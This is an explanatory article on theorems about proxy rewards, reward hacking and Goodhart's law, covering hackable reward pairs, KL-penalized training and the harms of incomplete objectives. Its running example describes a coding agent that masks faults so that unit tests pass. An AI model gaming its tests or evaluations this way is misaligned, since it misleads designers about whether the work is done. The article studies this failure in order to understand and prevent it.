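# What theorems on proxy optimization and unhackable reward functions establish

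## What is a proxy reward, and what can a theorem say about it?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring its behaviour and adjusting it towards behaviour that scores higher. Designers usually cannot write down the scoring function they would like, the *true reward*, which scores behaviour by what they want. The training algorithm instead optimizes a substitute called the *proxy reward*. *Reward hacking* occurs when a system reaches a high proxy reward through behaviour that does badly by the true reward. A small body of theorems describes when optimizing a proxy must lead to a bad result by the true reward, when it could, and how much true reward can be lost.

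The same gap exists wherever people manage by numbers. A school wants its pupils to understand mathematics, but understanding is hard to measure, so the head teacher looks at exam marks. This works well for a while, because pupils who understand more get higher marks. If the head then pays teachers by the marks, the teachers have a reason to drill past papers, and marks can rise without any gain in understanding. Here understanding is the true reward and the exam mark is the proxy.

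*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a coding agent, an AI system that maintains a company's software. The company wants software that works, but the agent's designers could reward it for each unit test its code passes. A unit test is a small program that checks whether one piece of code gives the expected result. The agent can also pass the tests by writing code that recognizes the tested inputs and returns the expected answers, without fixing the fault.

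These two functions have different names in different papers. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) call them a human's utility and a proxy utility in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call them a goal and a measure in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. The terms "true reward" and "proxy reward" cover both pairs.

### Policies, returns and visit counts

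Most of the theorems concern a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state (or a probability for each possible one), and a rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γᵗ.

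A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A language model is a policy whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token (a word or part of a word). The *return* of a policy is the total discounted reward it earns on average.

The return has a second form, and many of the proofs rest on it. The *visit counts* of a policy record how often, with later steps discounted, the policy takes each action in each state. The return is then the sum, over all pairs of a state and an action, of the reward for that pair times its visit count:

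J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

Here J(π) is the return of policy π, R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, and F(s, a) is the visit count.

Suppose the coding agent faces the same situation at every step and can either repair a fault or mask it so that the tests pass. The true reward is 1 for a repair and −1 for a mask. The proxy reward, which counts passed tests, is 0.8 for a repair and 1 for a mask, because a repair sometimes breaks a test elsewhere. With γ = 0.9, the discounted number of steps is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and each policy divides these 10 between the two actions.

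| Policy | Visit count, repair | Visit count, mask | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always repair | 10 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Repair 70% of the time | 7 | 3 | 4 | 8.6 |
| Repair 20% of the time | 2 | 8 | −6 | 9.6 |
| Always mask | 0 | 10 | −10 | 10 |

The true return in the row for 70% is 7 × 1 + 3 × (−1) = 4, and the proxy return is 7 × 0.8 + 3 × 1 = 8.6. The environment and the policy fix the visit counts, here 7 and 3, and a reward function supplies only the weights. Comparing two reward functions therefore means comparing two sets of weights on the same counts. The return is linear in the counts, so a policy whose counts lie halfway between those of two others has a return halfway between theirs. With many states, the counts are harder to calculate because an action affects which states come later, but the return is still a weighted sum of them. Some papers multiply the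 counts by 1 − γ so that they add up to 1. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) does this and calls the result an occupancy measure.

The theorems about pairs of reward functions use three terms from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022). Two reward functions form a *hackable pair* if one policy has a strictly higher return than another under the first function and a strictly lower return under the second. The true and proxy rewards in the table are such a pair, because repairing 70% of the time has a higher true return than repairing 20% of the time (4 against −6) but a lower proxy return (8.6 against 9.6). A reward is *trivial* if it gives every policy in the set the same return, as a payment of 1 for either action would. Two rewards are *equivalent* if they rank the policies in the set in the same order. Paying 3 for a repair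 and 1 for a mask is equivalent to the true reward here, because both returns increase with the share of repairs.

A *simplification* is a proxy that turns some strict rankings of the true reward into ties and changes nothing else. For example, we can add a third action, repairing the fault and documenting the repair, with a true reward of 2, and consider only the three policies that each stick to a single action. A proxy that gives 1 for either kind of repair and 0 for masking is a simplification of the true reward on those policies, because it ties the two kinds of repair and keeps masking last. All four definitions depend on the set of policies, and a pair of rewards that is unhackable on a small set can be hackable on a larger one.

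*Regret* is the true return that designers lose by following the policy with the highest proxy return instead of the one with the highest true return. In the table, "always mask" has the highest proxy return but a true return of −10. The highest available true return is 10, so the regret is 20.

### Where proxy rewards come from

For language models, the proxy is often itself a neural network, called a *reward model*. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes the usual way of building one. Human annotators or another AI model compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then train a network to score answers so that the recorded choices are as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into a probability of being chosen. If two answers score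 2 and 1, the formula gives the higher-scoring one a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%.

Reinforcement learning then changes the language model so that its answers score higher. The model as it stood before this stage is the *base policy*, and the developers try to keep the trained policy from straying far from it. They do this by subtracting a penalty, so that the algorithm maximizes

average reward − β × KL(trained policy, base policy).

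The *KL divergence* measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average, over answers that the trained policy gives, of the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the trained policy and its probability under the base policy. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the trained policy favours answers that the base policy would seldom give. The number β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized.

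In the coding agent example, let the base policy repair 70% of the time and let the algorithm maximize the proxy from the table at each step, under the penalty. The policy that maximizes this objective multiplies each action's base probability by e to the power of proxy reward/β, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. With β = 0.5, the share of masking rises from 30% to 39%, at a KL divergence of about 0.02. With β = 0.1, it rises to 76%, at a divergence of about 0.45, and the true reward per step falls from 0.4 to −0.52. *Optimization pressure* is how far training pushes the policy towards high proxy reward, and a smaller β means more of it. In this example the true reward falls from the start. In experiments with real reward models it often rises at first, and *overoptimization* is the later stage, when the proxy reward still rises but the true reward falls.

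A programmatic check, such as a set of unit tests or a program that compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, follows a rule that a programmer writes, so nobody has to fit it to human choices. A reward model can go wrong when it extrapolates to answers unlike those in its training data, whereas a check applies the same rule to every answer and goes wrong where the rule leaves something out. Wang and colleagues point out that a check on final answers gives a sound derivation and a fabricated one the same score if both reach the right result. Developers can also combine the two sources. Marklund and colleagues list test counts, human judgements and a written constitution as possible ingredients of a single reward for the coding agent.

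The proxy's error is the proxy reward minus the true reward. Several results depend on how often this error is very large. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Under an exponential law with mean 1, the chance that the error exceeds 10 is about 1 in 22,000, and the chance that it exceeds 100 is effectively zero. Under a heavy-tailed law in which the chance of exceeding x is 1/x², those chances are 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000.

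### Goodhart's law

People worried about proxies long before reward models existed, and the standard reference comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks began setting targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to pick the monetary aggregate (one of several ways of counting the money in an economy) that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the aggregates the banks had picked.

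In a first-person account that a central-banking blog republished as *Goodhart's law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls remarking at a Sydney conference in July 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" when the authorities use it for control. He describes the remark as a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He repeated this to the interviewer in Radix UK's *Big data*, adding that the line had made him better known than hundreds of academic articles. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which held the conference, credits his paper on British monetary management with the first reference to the law.

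The version of Goodhart's law that most people quote is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was writing about examinations, and Keith Hoskin had put the idea in nearly the same words a year earlier. Her sentence is easier to remember than Goodhart's and makes a stronger claim, since Goodhart said only that a regularity "tends" to collapse.

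A designer cannot learn from either sentence which measures fail, how much optimization makes them fail, or whether a failed measure is useless or harmful. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four mechanisms behind the law. The theorems go further by establishing what follows in a defined mathematical setting.

### Possibility, guarantee and bound

The theorems make three kinds of claim. Readers who mix them up will take some results for predictions that they are not.

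A *possibility* claim is that some pair of policies exists on which the proxy and the true reward disagree. Skalse and colleagues prove one: if the set contains every policy, any two reward functions that are neither trivial nor equivalent form a hackable pair. The result assumes very little about the environment beyond finite numbers of states and actions, and it covers nearly every proxy that anyone would use. But Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Training may never move from the better policy of the pair to the worse one, and the two may differ only slightly.

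A *guarantee* covers every optimizer of the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under stated conditions on what people value and which trade-offs the world forces, any optimizer that keeps raising a proxy which omits something people care about eventually drives their utility below any given level. Such a theorem implies that the proxy and people's utility rank some pair of policies in opposite order, but the existence of such a pair does not imply a guarantee. Because the result concerns the limit, it does not establish when the harm occurs, and a designer who stops early may still leave people better off. Applying the theorem also requires checking that the real situation meets its conditions.

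A *bound* states that a quantity, such as the loss, is at most or at least a given amount. Laidlaw and colleagues prove one for proxies that correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour. If the algorithm maximizes the proxy minus a suitable penalty for straying from that behaviour, the true reward improves by at least a calculable amount. Marklund and colleagues derive a lower bound on the information a designer would have to supply to make an objective safe.

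How useful a bound is depends on its size and on what one must know to compute it. In the coding example, the true reward per step always lies between −1 and 1, so no proxy can cause a regret above 20, but this bound is too loose to rule anything out. The bound of Laidlaw and colleagues is more informative, but it requires the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. A designer can estimate that correlation only by obtaining some trustworthy judgements of the true reward, and the proxy was needed because those were missing.

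## In what ways does a proxy come apart from its goal?

The remedy for a failing proxy depends on which of the four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law caused the failure. Garrabrant listed the mechanisms in an online post in December 2017. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) then gave each one a simple model and divided some of them further.

In their setting, a regulator, such as a government, a manager or the designer of a training algorithm, cannot observe the goal (the true reward). The regulator instead uses a metric (the proxy reward) and permits only states of the world in which the metric reaches some threshold. A higher threshold means stronger selection. Selection alone can cause regressional and extremal failures. A causal failure arises when the regulator intervenes in the world instead of choosing among existing cases, and an adversarial failure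 requires a second agent with its own aims.

### Regressional: selecting for error

An option can get a high proxy score because its true value is high or because an error happens to raise its score, and selecting for high scores favours both. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents that are part of the world they act on, gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest recruits will usually not be the best players.

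Manheim and Garrabrant model the proxy as the goal plus normally distributed noise. Suppose that the candidates' true values V follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the error X is an independent normal with mean 0 and variance e². The proxy score is U = V + X, which has variance 1 + e², and the expected true value of a candidate with score u is

E[V | U = u] = u / (1 + e²).

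The proof uses the difference V − U/(1 + e²). Its covariance with U is 1 − (1 + e²)/(1 + e²) = 0, and jointly normal quantities with zero covariance are independent, so the difference averages zero at every proxy score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves a version for any means and variances.

With e² = 1, a candidate who scores 3 has an expected true value of 1.5. The table gives the averages for the same e² when a designer picks the candidate with the highest proxy score from a group.

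| Candidates | Proxy score of the pick | True value of the pick | True value of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

When e² = 1, the selected candidate's true value is on average half its proxy score, and searching through more candidates still raises the expected true value. More search helps for any e², because the slope 1/(1 + e²) is always positive. Weakening the KL penalty in training also helps. In this model, a penalty of strength β moves the average proxy score to (1 + e²)/β and the average true value to 1/β, so both rise as β falls. Regressional error of this kind therefore never makes stronger selection harmful. Gao and colleagues use this result to interpret their experiments, in which the true reward eventually fell as the proxy reward rose, so either the errors were not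 of this kind or another mechanism was at work.

The proxy does become worse at distinguishing between the top candidates as selection tightens. In the same normal model, El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the correlation between proxy and true value is 1/√(1 + e²) over all candidates, but falls extremely slowly towards zero among the top scorers. With e = 0.2, the overall correlation is 0.98, and by their rough rule the proxy remains informative until the designer keeps fewer than about one candidate in 270,000.

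That reassurance depends on the normal distribution, but the verbal definition of the regressional variant covers any error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error is independent of the true value and has a light enough tail, and the true value has no upper limit, then the expected true value grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the independent error is heavy-tailed, the gain can instead shrink to zero.

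Manheim and Garrabrant write that the regressional effect "cannot be avoided", while *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest form to beat, by using Bayes' rule. They are talking about different losses. Bayes' rule here means dividing each score by 1 + e², which removes the disappointment. If every candidate's error has the same variance, the ranking doesn't change, and only a more accurate proxy can close the gap between the last two columns of the table. If the variances differ, the division can change which candidate is chosen. A candidate who scores 3 on a test with e² = 4 has an expected true value of 0.6, while one who scores 2 on a test with e² = 0.25 has an expected true value of 1.6.

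### Extremal: leaving the region where the proxy worked

Strong selection can lead to states unlike any in which the designer checked the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways the proxy can then fail. In a *change in regime*, the relationship between the proxy and the goal is different in the new states. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for, so its readings stop predicting damage when the damage is greatest. In *model insufficiency*, the designer has fitted a formula that was good enough over the observed range but is too simple to hold outside it.

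Suppose, for example, that the true value of an answer x hundred words long is x − 0.1x², and that the training answers have up to 200 words. The best straight line through those answers is about 0.8x + 0.07, which is never wrong by more than 0.07 in that range. But the true value peaks at 500 words and falls to zero at 1,000, where the line gives 8.07. At 1,200 words the answer is worse than no answer. Discounting for random error would not help, because this example contains no noise. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal failures to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and adds that extremal failures are harder to anticipate because the change can be abrupt.

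*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the closest formal counterpart. The visit counts of all possible policies form a convex shape with flat faces. An optimizer that follows the steepest increase in proxy return moves through this shape in a straight line until it hits a face, then moves along that face in whatever direction still raises the proxy return. If the angle between the proxy and true reward functions (measured after discarding the parts that cannot affect the ranking of policies) is below 90°, the true return rises until the optimizer hits the face, but may fall afterward.

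The coding agent example can illustrate this with three actions and 10 discounted steps. Repairing a fault has a true reward of 2 and a proxy reward of 1. Writing easy new tests has a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 2, and doing nothing has a reward of 0 on both. The agent starts by choosing actions at random.

| Stage | Repair | Easy tests | Nothing | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
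| Start | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 10 | 10 |
| No idle steps left | 3.3 | 6.7 | 0 | 13.3 | 16.7 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

At first the agent replaces idle steps with test-writing, which increases both rewards. Once the idle steps run out, it can increase the proxy only by giving up repairs. Neither reward function changes, so the failure comes from the limits on what the agent can do, whereas in Manheim and Garrabrant's models it comes from the measure. In both cases, the proxy works until optimization reaches a limit.

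Karwowski and colleagues also looked for such drops in small artificial environments, including grids, trees and random transition tables, with randomly drawn reward functions. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments, which shows that the drop can occur without a special construction. The frequency depends on how they drew the environments and rewards, so it is not an estimate of how often the drop occurs in language models.

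Gao and colleagues consider extremal failure the main reason for the decline in their experiments, since optimization moves a language model's answers away from those the reward model was trained on. They also liken it to the case Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied, where the proxy omits something people value. A designer can counter extremal failure by keeping the policy near familiar behaviour, stopping optimization early, or collecting new judgements on unfamiliar behaviour to repair the proxy for such behaviour.

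### Causal: moving the measure without the goal

A proxy can correlate with a goal without influencing it. The correlation can then break when a regulator acts on the proxy, though it survives when the regulator only picks among existing cases. In Manheim and Garrabrant's plainest example, a teacher changes the grades, which raises students' marks without teaching them anything. They call this *metric manipulation*, and the coding agent that masks a fault so that the tests pass is doing the same thing. They also describe regulators who intervene on a shared cause of the metric and the goal, or on an intermediate step between them.

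*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates the mechanism in a reward model. A hidden variable, user engagement, raises both the quality of an answer's content and the length of the answer. People's preferences depend only on the content, but the reward model receives a noisy measure of the content together with the length. Because the measure is noisy, length gives some extra information about quality, so the fitted model rewards longer answers.

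In a numerical example, quality and length each equal engagement plus noise, and the content measure equals quality plus noise. Engagement and all the noise terms are independent with variance 1. If people's preference is twice the quality, the best linear fit to preference, used as the reward, gives the content measure a weight of 1.2 and length a weight of 0.4. Among naturally occurring answers, each extra unit of length goes with half a unit of extra quality on average, so choosing longer answers tends to select better ones. But padding an answer by five units raises its reward by 2 without improving its quality. If the content measure had no noise, the weight on length would be zero.

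In the simulation, a causal estimation method brings the weight on length to about zero. It worked in a setting where the researchers had built the causal structure themselves and knew which variable to adjust for. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) applies a related correction to systems that use a reward model to guide reasoning, and reports less reward hacking without retraining the reward model or the model it guides.

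Outside a simulation, someone has to work out the causal structure. In a follow-up post, *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim argues that caution can contain regressional and extremal failures but that causal failures are harder to avoid. For example, a campaign to kill crop-eating birds may go wrong because the birds also eat other pests, and people may not notice until long afterwards. Telling an AI system to keep its impact small does not help if it predicts that impact with the same mistaken model.

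Theorems about pairs of reward functions do not depend on why the proxy differs from the goal. In a Markov decision process, the spurious weight on length is a wrong number in the proxy reward, and the hackability result of Skalse and colleagues applies whatever caused the error. The causal variant therefore gets most of its precision from causal statistics.

### Adversarial: when somebody else is optimizing

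In the remaining variant, another agent knows or learns the metric and uses that knowledge for its own ends. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two situations. In one, the *cobra effect*, the regulator creates the incentive. The name comes from a story, which they say may be apocryphal, that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward.

In *adversarial misalignment*, the agent already has its own goal and filters the options before the regulator sees them. The model is easiest to follow when each quantity is +1 or −1 with equal chance. The regulator's metric is the regulator's goal plus an error X. The agent keeps only options for which its own goal multiplied by X equals 1. This filter alone doesn't help the agent, because its goal is still −1 in half of the remaining options. But the regulator then picks the options with the top metric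 score of 2. These all have X = 1, so the agent's goal is also 1 in all of them.

The filter depends on the agent knowing the metric, so keeping the metric secret would prevent this case for as long as the secret lasted. The regulator could prevent the cobra effect by paying for the goal itself, if it could measure the goal.

Work on proxy rewards has less theory for this variant than for the other three. Manheim and Garrabrant offer only small models and say that further dynamics remain to be explored. Gao and colleagues did not expect their 2022 experiments to capture this variant, because they judged the models too weak to manipulate a proxy actively. They warn that their fitted curves may fail once models can. As related formal work, Karwowski and colleagues mention a 2023 analysis by Christopher Hennessy and Goodhart himself of what happens when a machine learning model evaluates an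 agent's actions. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites a proof by Wang and Huang that an agent optimizing an evaluation with finitely many dimensions must under-invest in the kinds of quality the evaluation omits. This damage follows from the gap in the evaluation and requires no hostile intent.

### A classification of causes

The taxonomy classifies reasons for failure without estimating how often each one occurs or how much damage it does. Garrabrant presented the list as "(at least) four" mechanisms, and the categories can overlap. Gao and colleagues use overlong answers to illustrate both the extremal and the causal variant. A reward model may have learned that longer answers are better, which is true only up to a point, or length may never have made answers better. Someone who sees only the long answers cannot tell which explanation applies, although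 the remedies differ.

The regressional variant fits awkwardly under Goodhart's name. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between goal and proxy, but in the normal model the expected true value is u/(1 + e²) at every score u, however extreme. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that Goodhart's law "does not hold" in this model until selection becomes very strict. One could reasonably call the regressional variant ordinary measurement error and keep Goodhart's name for the other variants.

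The adversarial variant differs from the others because it is defined by who causes the failure, with the mechanism left open. Manheim and Garrabrant say the other agent works through the regressional, extremal or causal mechanisms, and they treat breeding cobras as a case of metric manipulation. The causal variant has also confused readers. One asked on Manheim's follow-up post what would count as a true case, and the reply described an AI system that, when asked for water, serves ordinary and heavy water in equal parts. That looks more like a badly specified request.

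The survey by Wang and colleagues instead classifies exploits by what the policy exploits: surface features such as length, answers that the evaluator cannot tell apart, the evaluator itself, or the environment around it. This classification is useful to an engineer who has found an exploit and wants to know which component to fix. Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme is closer to the theorems, because its categories correspond to different assumptions about the error, the available behaviour and the other agents involved.

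## When does optimizing an incomplete objective do unlimited harm?

A proxy can fail through any of the four mechanisms and still do little harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove exactly when optimizing a proxy that omits something people value must do unlimited harm.

### Attributes, resources and floors

The model describes the state of the world by a list of numbers called *attributes*, each measuring something a person values. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of a content recommendation system, the four attributes are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. *Utility*, their name for the true reward, is a continuous function of all the attributes and strictly increases with each one when the others stay the same.

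A cost function C represents the limit on resources. It also increases strictly with each attribute, and a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0. When C(s) = 0, raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute has a *floor*, the lowest value it can take.

The person cannot write down the whole utility function, so the optimizer receives a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes and increases strictly with each of those. The remaining attributes are *neglected*, and the proxy neither rewards nor penalizes reducing them. The optimizer then moves the world along a continuous path of feasible states, and the proxy approaches the highest value that any feasible state allows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about the optimizer, so it may take any such path at any speed. The model contains no uncertainty and no learning.

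### Neglected attributes go to their floors

Theorem 1 states that if the optimizer's path converges to some state, every neglected attribute is at its floor in that state.

To see why, suppose a neglected attribute were still above its floor at the end of the path. The optimizer could lower it slightly without changing the proxy, then spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy covers. This would raise the proxy, but the path ends where the proxy is highest. The proof does not use the assumption that utility increases with every attribute. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* points out that the theorem therefore also covers a proxy made of things that people do not value in themselves but believe to go along with what they value.

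Theorem 1 does not establish that anyone is worse off. Suppose the world has two attributes, x and y, and starts at (0, 0). Utility is x + y, and the proxy is x alone. The resource limit could be either eˣ + eʸ ≤ 2 or x + y ≤ 0. Under both, (0, 0) uses up all the resources and no feasible state has a higher utility.

| Floor on y | Final x if eˣ + eʸ ≤ 2 | Final utility | Final x if x + y ≤ 0 | Final utility |
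|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.49 | −0.51 | 1 | 0 |
| −3 | 0.67 | −2.33 | 3 | 0 |
| −10 | 0.69 | −9.31 | 10 | 0 |
| −100 | 0.69 | −99.31 | 100 | 0 |

In both cases y falls to its floor, as Theorem 1 requires. With the limit x + y ≤ 0, lowering y by one unit lets x rise by one unit, so x can rise indefinitely without any loss of utility. With the limit eˣ + eʸ ≤ 2, x stays below ln 2, or about 0.69, because eˣ would equal 2 there and eʸ is always positive. The optimizer keeps lowering y, for smaller and smaller gains in x, until y reaches its floor.

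### When the harm has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call a problem *u-costly* if utility ends up at or below the level u whenever the proxy approaches its highest feasible value, whatever path the optimizer takes. Theorem 2 then gives the exact condition for unlimited harm. The following two statements are equivalent:

- For every level u, the states that satisfy the resource limit and have a utility of at least u form a compact set.
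- For every level u, every incomplete proxy and every neglected attribute, there is a threshold such that the problem is u-costly if that attribute's floor lies below the threshold.

A set of points is *compact* if it is closed (it includes its own boundary) and bounded (it does not stretch to infinity). A disk with its edge is compact, while an infinite strip is not. In this model, compactness means that moving the world far enough in any direction leads to states that are either infeasible or worse than u. The definition of the set ignores the floors, so only the resource limit determines which states count as feasible here.

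With the limit eˣ + eʸ ≤ 2, neither x nor y can exceed 0.69. If the utility x + y must be at least −1, neither can be below −1.69, because the other could not make up the difference. The states with a utility of at least −1 therefore fit inside a square, and the same argument works for any other minimum utility. With the limit x + y ≤ 0, the states with a utility of at least −1 form an endless strip that includes (10, −10) and (100, −100).

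The proof that compactness leads to harm has three steps, and the example can illustrate them with u = −1.

1. A continuous function on a compact set reaches a highest value somewhere in it, so some feasible state with a utility of at least −1 has the highest proxy of all such states. Here that state is about (0.585, −1.585).
2. Starting from that state, lowering y a little frees resources to raise x. If the floor on y is below −1.585, the new state is feasible, and its proxy is above 0.585.
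3. The optimizer approaches the highest feasible proxy, so at some point it passes 0.585 for good. Every feasible state with x above 0.585 has a utility below −1, so utility stays below −1 from then on.

For the converse, suppose the set is not compact for some level u. Then there are feasible states arbitrarily far away with utility at least u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use these states to construct an incomplete proxy and a path that raises the proxy as far as possible while utility repeatedly returns to at least u. So when compactness fails, at least one incomplete proxy is not guaranteed to do unlimited harm, but others may still do so.

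An example from Neth can show both outcomes in the same world. The resource limit is x + y ≤ 5 and utility is x + 2y, so a unit of y uses as much of the resource as a unit of x but adds twice the utility. With floors of −100 on both attributes, optimizing y alone leads to (−100, 105) and a utility of 110, the best feasible result. Optimizing x alone leads to (105, −100) and a utility of −95. Lowering the floors further raises the utility from optimizing y and lowers the utility from optimizing x, both without limit.

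Compactness is hard to check directly, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give sufficient conditions for it in Proposition 1. They define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the extra utility from raising it slightly, divided by the extra cost. It measures how much utility a unit of resource buys when spent on that attribute. The states above every utility level form compact sets if:

- each attribute's sensitivity never increases as the attribute grows, and tends to zero;
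- utility and cost are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute; and
- raising any attribute by one unit always costs at least some fixed positive amount.

Under these conditions, putting more resources into one attribute eventually adds almost no utility. Each unit of resource taken from other attributes still reduces utility by at least as much as it did at the start, so total utility falls without limit.

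The limit eˣ + eʸ ≤ 2 has compact sets but does not satisfy the last condition, because lowering y from −10 to −11 frees almost no resources. The limit x + eˣ + y + eʸ ≤ 2 satisfies all three conditions. With a floor of −10 on y, optimizing x leads to x = 2.27 and a utility of −7.73. With a floor of −100, it leads to x = 4.58 and a utility of −95.42. Under this limit x has no upper bound, but each further gain requires a much larger reduction in y.

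### How much depends on the floors and the scale

Theorem 2 guarantees harm only if a neglected attribute can fall far enough. Suppose the first example, with the limit eˣ + eʸ ≤ 2, starts at (−1, −1), where there are resources to spare and utility is −2. If the floor on y is −2, optimizing x leads to (0.62, −2), where utility is −1.38, higher than at the start. If the floor is −10, utility ends at −9.31. Optimization lowers utility overall when the floor is below about −2.66. Neth makes the same point with a similar example and concludes that compactness is too weak to explain why proxies fail in practice, since it leaves open whether the real floors are low enough.

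He also argues that compactness is too strong, because it excludes any utility function that has a lowest possible value. If utility never falls below zero, the set of feasible states with utility of at least zero includes every feasible state, and it stretches to infinity because one can always lower an attribute. For example, replacing x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)) keeps all states in the same order but confines utility to between 0 and 1. The optimizer of x behaves exactly as before. With a floor of −10, utility falls from 0.5 to about 0.0001, close to the worst possible value, but the fall is no longer unlimited and Theorem 2 no longer applies.

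Theorem 2 concerns unlimited harm, which is possible only if utility has no lower bound. The theorem's most alarming feature therefore depends on how one measures utility. A designer who doubts that outcomes can become arbitrarily bad needs a different condition.

Neth proposes a condition called *Actual Balance*. It holds if some neglected attribute starts above its floor and every feasible state in which that attribute is at its floor is worse than the starting state. By Theorem 1, if the optimizer's path converges, that attribute ends at its floor, so people are worse off than if they had done nothing. The condition depends only on how utility ranks states, so the change of scale above doesn't affect it. In the first example, the condition holds for any floor below zero when the world starts at (0, 0). When the world starts at (−1, −1), it holds with a floor of −10 but not with a floor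 of −2.

Actual Balance is easier to defend in ordinary cases. Neth's example is a university department that maximizes its number of publications. The department may gain by publishing slightly less significant papers, but if significance falls to its minimum, no number of papers makes up for it. But his condition is closer to the conclusion than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, since it nearly assumes that the end point is bad. A reviewer for the machine learning conference NeurIPS made a similar complaint about Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition, paraphrasing their Theorem 2 as the claim that moving far must do great damage unless there is a way to move far without great damage. The reviewer added that much of the result depends on the assumption that everything increases strictly with each attribute.

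### Losses that have a limit

The recommender example shows a loss of a different size. Utility is the sum of the four attributes, and the resource limit caps the sum of their squares at 100. The best state sets every attribute to 5, for a utility of 20. The designers find community well-being and diversity hard to measure, so their proxy covers only advertising revenue and engagement quality. Suppose these two start at 2 each, while diversity and well-being start at 6 each, for a utility of 16. An optimizer that raises the two covered attributes equally, and takes equally from the other two once resources run out, passes through the best state. It then continues until the covered attributes reach 7.07 each and the others reach zero, for a utility of 14.1.

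The loss against the best state is 5.9, and against the start it is 1.9. If all four attributes had started at 3, for a utility of 12, the designers would have come out ahead. The final utility also improves with each attribute that the designers add to the proxy, if the proxy is the sum of those it covers:

| Attributes covered | Final utility |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 17.3 |
| 4 | 20 |

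Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present this example as one that meets the conditions of Theorem 2, but it cannot produce unlimited harm. A sum of squares increases with an attribute only while the attribute is positive. Below zero, lowering the attribute uses up resources instead of freeing them, so even with floors of −5, the optimizer would leave diversity and well-being at zero. Utility in the example rises and then falls, but only to 14.1.

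A finite budget has a similar effect in the model of *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026). The paper adapts a 1991 economics result by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that workers with several tasks shift their effort towards the tasks their employer can measure. In the model, an AI agent divides a fixed budget of effort between several qualities of its output, and effort improves each quality with diminishing returns. An evaluation covers only some of the qualities. The agent acts as if it maximized a mixture of the evaluation and the designer's true objective, with a weight λ between 0 and 1 on the evaluation. It therefore puts too little effort into the other qualities, and Wang and Huang prove that this always leaves the designer worse off than the best division of effort would.

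For example, suppose there are two equally important qualities, each worth the square root of the effort spent on it, and a budget of 10. The evaluation covers only the first and gives it the same weight as the designer does. The best division is 5 and 5, for a total value of 4.47. With λ = 0.5, the agent spends 8 on the first quality and 2 on the second, and the total falls by 5% to 4.24. With λ = 0.9, the agent spends 9.9 on the first, and the loss is 23%. Even if the evaluation alone determined the agent's behaviour, the loss would be 29%, because the unmeasured quality can't fall below zero. Wang and Huang also show that the share of qualities an evaluation covers shrinks towards zero as an agent gains more tools, unless spending on evaluation grows at least as fast as the square of the number of tools. For any given set of tools and budget, the loss cannot exceed the value of the best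 outcome, although their abstract describes the resulting distortion as growing "without bound".

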